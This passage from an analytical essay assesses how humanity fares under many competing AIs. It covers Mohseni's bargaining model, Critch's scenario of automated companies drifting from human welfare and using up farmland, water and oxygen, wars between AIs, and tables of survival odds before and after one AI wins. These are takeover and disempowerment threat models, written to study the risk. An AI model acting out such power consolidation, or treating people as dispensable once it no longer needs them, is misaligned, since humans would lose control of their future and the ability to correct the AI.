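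Mohseni's model shows how this bargaining power runs out. Let θ be how productive the AI is without people, as a fraction of how productive it is with them. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − θ of all resources to keep them cooperating. Let s be how many times more productive AI has made the resources in human hands. People then need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI, so trade alone can achieve this only if

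1/s < 1 − θ

If s is 10, people need a tenth of all resources, and trade stops being enough once the AI can produce 90% as much without them. When the AI no longer needs them at all, they must be able to threaten more than a tenth of its output, which gets harder as its output grows. Once they can't, only an AI that cares about people will leave them as well off as before.

But people could survive and still be much worse off than before AI. The model also treats the AIs mostly as a single party, so it leaves out any need they have for laws among themselves. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's counterargument that an AI with no need for humans also has less reason to harm them.

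### Harm that nobody intends

Andrew Critch describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) how people could die out without any AI having a reason to kill them. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, too fast for human banks and auditors to follow. For years people enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals no longer align with human welfare, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

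Critch tells the story several times, changing which jobs are automated first and how the banks respond, but it ends the same way each time. He argues that competition pushes towards this outcome whoever carries out each step, so fixing one AI or one company wouldn't be enough.

The weakest part of the scenario is the drift in the companies' goals. A fully automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could trade just as quickly and produce just as cheaply, and it would have a reason to preserve the oxygen they need. Competition to automate therefore isn't enough to produce the scenario's ending. Faithful companies would also have to be unable to stop the pollution, or unable to compete with those that ignored it. Each shareholder might gain from his own company's pollution while losing from everyone else's, a familiar problem that governments sometimes solve. Property law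 would help only if it covered air and water as well as houses and bank accounts.

Wars between AIs could do the same kind of damage much faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humans could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs were aligned. AIs can restore themselves from backups, but people need harvests every year. A war that destroyed only 5% of the AIs' property would give them little reason to make peace, but it could still ruin most of the world's farmland. If the AIs followed instructions from human leaders, those leaders would at least face the same danger.

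People might also start a war themselves. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AIs are unusually likely to miss chances for peace, because AIs' abilities are hard to measure and their inner workings hard to interpret. Humanity would also be losing strength relative to AIs, which would give it a reason to fight early. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious conflict before such AI exists.

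### How the risk adds up

A risk that is small in any one year can become large over a long interval. If the chance that everyone dies is 1% a year, humans have a 61% chance of surviving 50 years but only about a 1.5% chance of surviving 420. Consolidation would take those 420 years if the leader grew one percentage point a year faster than its rival. Nobody has measured the yearly risk, and it could change over time.

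| Yearly risk of extinction | Survive 10 years | Survive 50 years | Survive 420 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 90% | 61% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% throughout | 99% | 95% | 66% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every ten years | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| Starts at 1%, doubles every ten years | 87% | 0.9% | 0 |

The risk might fall if AIs settled their disputes and got better at monitoring each other, or rise if people kept losing bargaining power, as Mohseni expects. If the risk fell fast enough, nearly all the danger would come in the first few decades, and a longer interval would add almost no danger.

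Uncertainty about the rate also improves the long-run odds. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, which would give a 12% chance of surviving 420 years. The true chance is 49%, because people would very probably survive if the lower figure were right.

Humans must then also survive the winner. For survival alone, a long interval is worse than early consolidation if

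chance of surviving the interval × chance of surviving a late winner < chance of surviving an early winner

A victory by one AI would undermine Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison of one AI with many. If the winner is random, the chance that it is aligned is still 10%, so having many AIs only postpones the gamble. If humans also face a 1% risk each year of not surviving the wait, waiting 50 years lowers their overall chance of survival from 10% to 6%. To offset this, the chance of surviving the winner would have to rise to about 17%. After 420 years, no improvement could offset the wait. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer if conflict among many AIs were persistent enough.

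Humans have better prospects if the AIs merge by agreement. If the aligned tenth could insist on a tenth of all resources, people would probably survive with far more than they have now, whichever AIs held the rest.

If the early winner were a company or state with an obedient AI, its leaders would presumably want humanity to continue. If people had a 95% chance of surviving under them, even ten years of rivalry with a 1% risk each year would be worse for survival, no matter how benevolent the eventual winner was. Many people might still choose the ten years of rivalry, because the early winner could leave everyone outside a small group with no say in the future.

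The best argument for a longer interval is that people could use it to correct mistakes. Suppose the chance that the winner would kill everyone starts at 90% and halves every ten years as people learn to build safer AIs, while the interval itself carries a 1% risk each year.

| Length of interval | Survive the interval | Survive the winner | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10% |
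| 10 years | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| 28 years | 75% | 87% | 66% |
| 50 years | 61% | 97% | 59% |
| 100 years | 37% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 229 years | 10% | Almost 100% | 10% |

On these invented numbers, the best interval is about 28 years, and any interval up to 229 years is better than none. Faster learning would make the best interval shorter and safer. If people learned nothing, it would be best to have no interval.

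People can correct a mistake only if they survive it and still have the power to replace the AI that made it. If they kept their lives and incomes but lost control in the fifth year, they could no longer act on what they had learned, and the yearly risk would continue. Any further improvement in the eventual winner would depend on the AIs.
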